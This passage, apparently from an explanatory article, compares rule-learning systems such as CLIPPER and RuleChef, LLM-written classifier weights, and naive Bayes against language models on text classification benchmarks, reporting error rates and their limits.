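| Spam text messages | 2.0% | 3.7% | 6.1% |
| Spam YouTube comments | 8.3% | 34.0% | 6.6% |
| Amazon review sentences | 19.2% | 29.0% | 29.1% |
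| IMDb review sentences | 24.8% | 34.7% | 37.2% |
| Yelp review sentences | 19.6% | 28.8% | 27.4% |

Most of CLIPPER's gain over SLIPPER came from choosing better words rather than from using more complicated patterns. CLIPPER's average error was 16.4% when it could test only for the presence of words and 14.8% with regular expressions, against 26.0% for SLIPPER. A search can select words only by how they occur in the training examples, while a language model can identify "superb" as praise even if the word occurs just once.

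The comparison doesn't include logistic regression on word counts, which is usually a stronger baseline for text than a short list of rules. The rules also get one review sentence in five wrong, which limits their use even though they are easy to read.

In another system, *RuleChef* (Kovács, Verdha and Recski, 2026), a language model writes an initial set of rules and then revises them to fix their mistakes. Kumar and colleagues compared RuleChef with CLIPPER on queries to a bank, using five of the 77 intents in the BANKING77 dataset, such as asking about an exchange rate or a card that hasn't arrived. With 200 training queries, CLIPPER's error was 8.0% and RuleChef's was 39.7%.

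This gap is partly due to the comparison assigning the most common intent to every query that RuleChef's rules didn't match, which was about half of them. In RuleChef's own evaluation, which used a different language model, the rules found the right intent for 61.0% of queries, but 97.6% of the answers they gave were right. A system could use such rules for the queries they match and send the rest to a language model or a person.

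RuleChef's evaluation also gives an idea of how far rules fall short of direct classification. A language model prompted with each query was right 98.0% of the time, and a logistic regression on sentence embeddings 95.0%. On 200 queries, these accuracies mean 4 and 10 mistakes, while CLIPPER's best rules would make about 16.

### Weights written without reading any articles

A language model can also write the weights of a classifier directly. Ok and Lee (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the names of the four AG News topics and a list of the 2,000 most common words in the articles. Claude wrote a weight for every word and topic without seeing any of the articles. The resulting bag-of-words classifier has 8,012 numbers and was 84.5% accurate.

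Ok and Lee estimate that an identical model trained from random weights needs about 4,200 labelled articles to match the one with Claude's weights, based on tests at 1,000 and 10,000. Training also used 2,000 labelled articles to choose its settings, so the real saving in labels is larger. With 100 labels, training from random weights reached 63.6%, while training from Claude's weights reached 84.7%. With 10,000, the two were almost equal (86.6% and 86.8%).

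Claude may have learned about AG News, a well-known public collection, during training, so this saving might be smaller on a new set of topics. Claude also wrote weights for a small transformer, which scored slightly lower (83.7%) even though it can use word order. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) suggests a reason with its hypothesis that a language model first works out a symbolic solution and then expresses it as weights, so the result is still a program. In 21 networks that a language model wrote for language tasks, 99% of the weights were exactly zero.

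The method fails when the inputs have no meaning of their own. Networks that Claude wrote to classify small photographs from raw pixels were only 21% to 28% accurate, compared with 10% for guessing. Ok and Lee point out that a writer can state the meaning of a weight on a word but not of a weight on a pixel.

### Where patterns stop working

Regular expressions have the same problems with context as handwritten features. One of CLIPPER's rules returns "Female" if a medical note contains "woman", "female" or "girl". CLIPPER would mislabel a note about a man who lives with a woman unless other rules outweighed this one.

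On the medical notes, the rules were good at extracting values but poor at identifying which medical calculator a note called for. For values such as a patient's age or sodium level, which usually appear in a few standard formats, CLIPPER's F1 was 93.7%, close to the 95.3% of patterns that the team wrote with Claude Fable 5.1, a much stronger model. With 55 calculators to choose from, CLIPPER was only 28.5% accurate with the largest training set, and SLIPPER did slightly better (30.9%). Some notes may suit several calculators, which would make a perfect score impossible, but the rules clearly don't capture what most notes are about.

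RuleChef's results on legal texts were similar, with an F1 of 85.1% for dates and times but about 40% for demographic details, which have no fixed format. In *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026), 48 existing regular expressions recognised 84% of documents containing passwords or keys, but none of the confidential or medical ones. A fine-tuned language model recognised 96% of the documents containing passwords or keys, 100% of the confidential ones and 68% of the medical ones. The regular expressions were designed for items with a fixed format, so they missed the confidential and medical documents partly because nobody had tried to write expressions for them.

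Writing facts into a program doesn't replace a learned representation either. Ok and Lee had Claude write a model for multiple-choice science questions, and Claude wrote a table of facts with a fixed procedure for looking them up. After four rounds of improvement, the model was 54.4% accurate, compared with 25% for guessing. A small pretrained language model, fine-tuned on such questions, reached 82.1%.

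The accuracy lost by not using a language model to classify texts directly depends on the task. *LLMs or Naive Bayes?* (Sada, Mishin and colleagues, 2026) compared naive Bayes, trained on 10,000 labelled texts, with language models that received no examples. On AG News, naive Bayes was 89.1% accurate and the best language model 89.0%. On Amazon reviews, naive Bayes was 88.2% accurate and the best language model 98.0%, but those reviews may have been in the language models' training data. On a less familiar sentiment task, naive Bayes was more accurate, at 81.7% to 73.0%. All the language models tested were open models, and the strongest models of late 2026 would probably do better.

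### What becomes cheaper

Experts used to spend a lot of time handcrafting features, while a CLIPPER run on a table costs about $0.04. Correcting the rules is also quick. RuleChef's team noticed that a rule for quantities also matched case numbers such as "1432/03", and wrote one sentence telling the system to exclude them. A single 92-second round of revision handled this comment and two others, and F1 for quantities rose from 5.7% to 35.6%. F1 for demographic details, which nobody had commented on, fell by 2.7 points, so each revision still needs testing on every category.

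Someone also has to notice the fault, which is easier with ten rules than with the 460,552 features of an old part-of-speech tagger. But a language model can now write rules faster than a person can check them.
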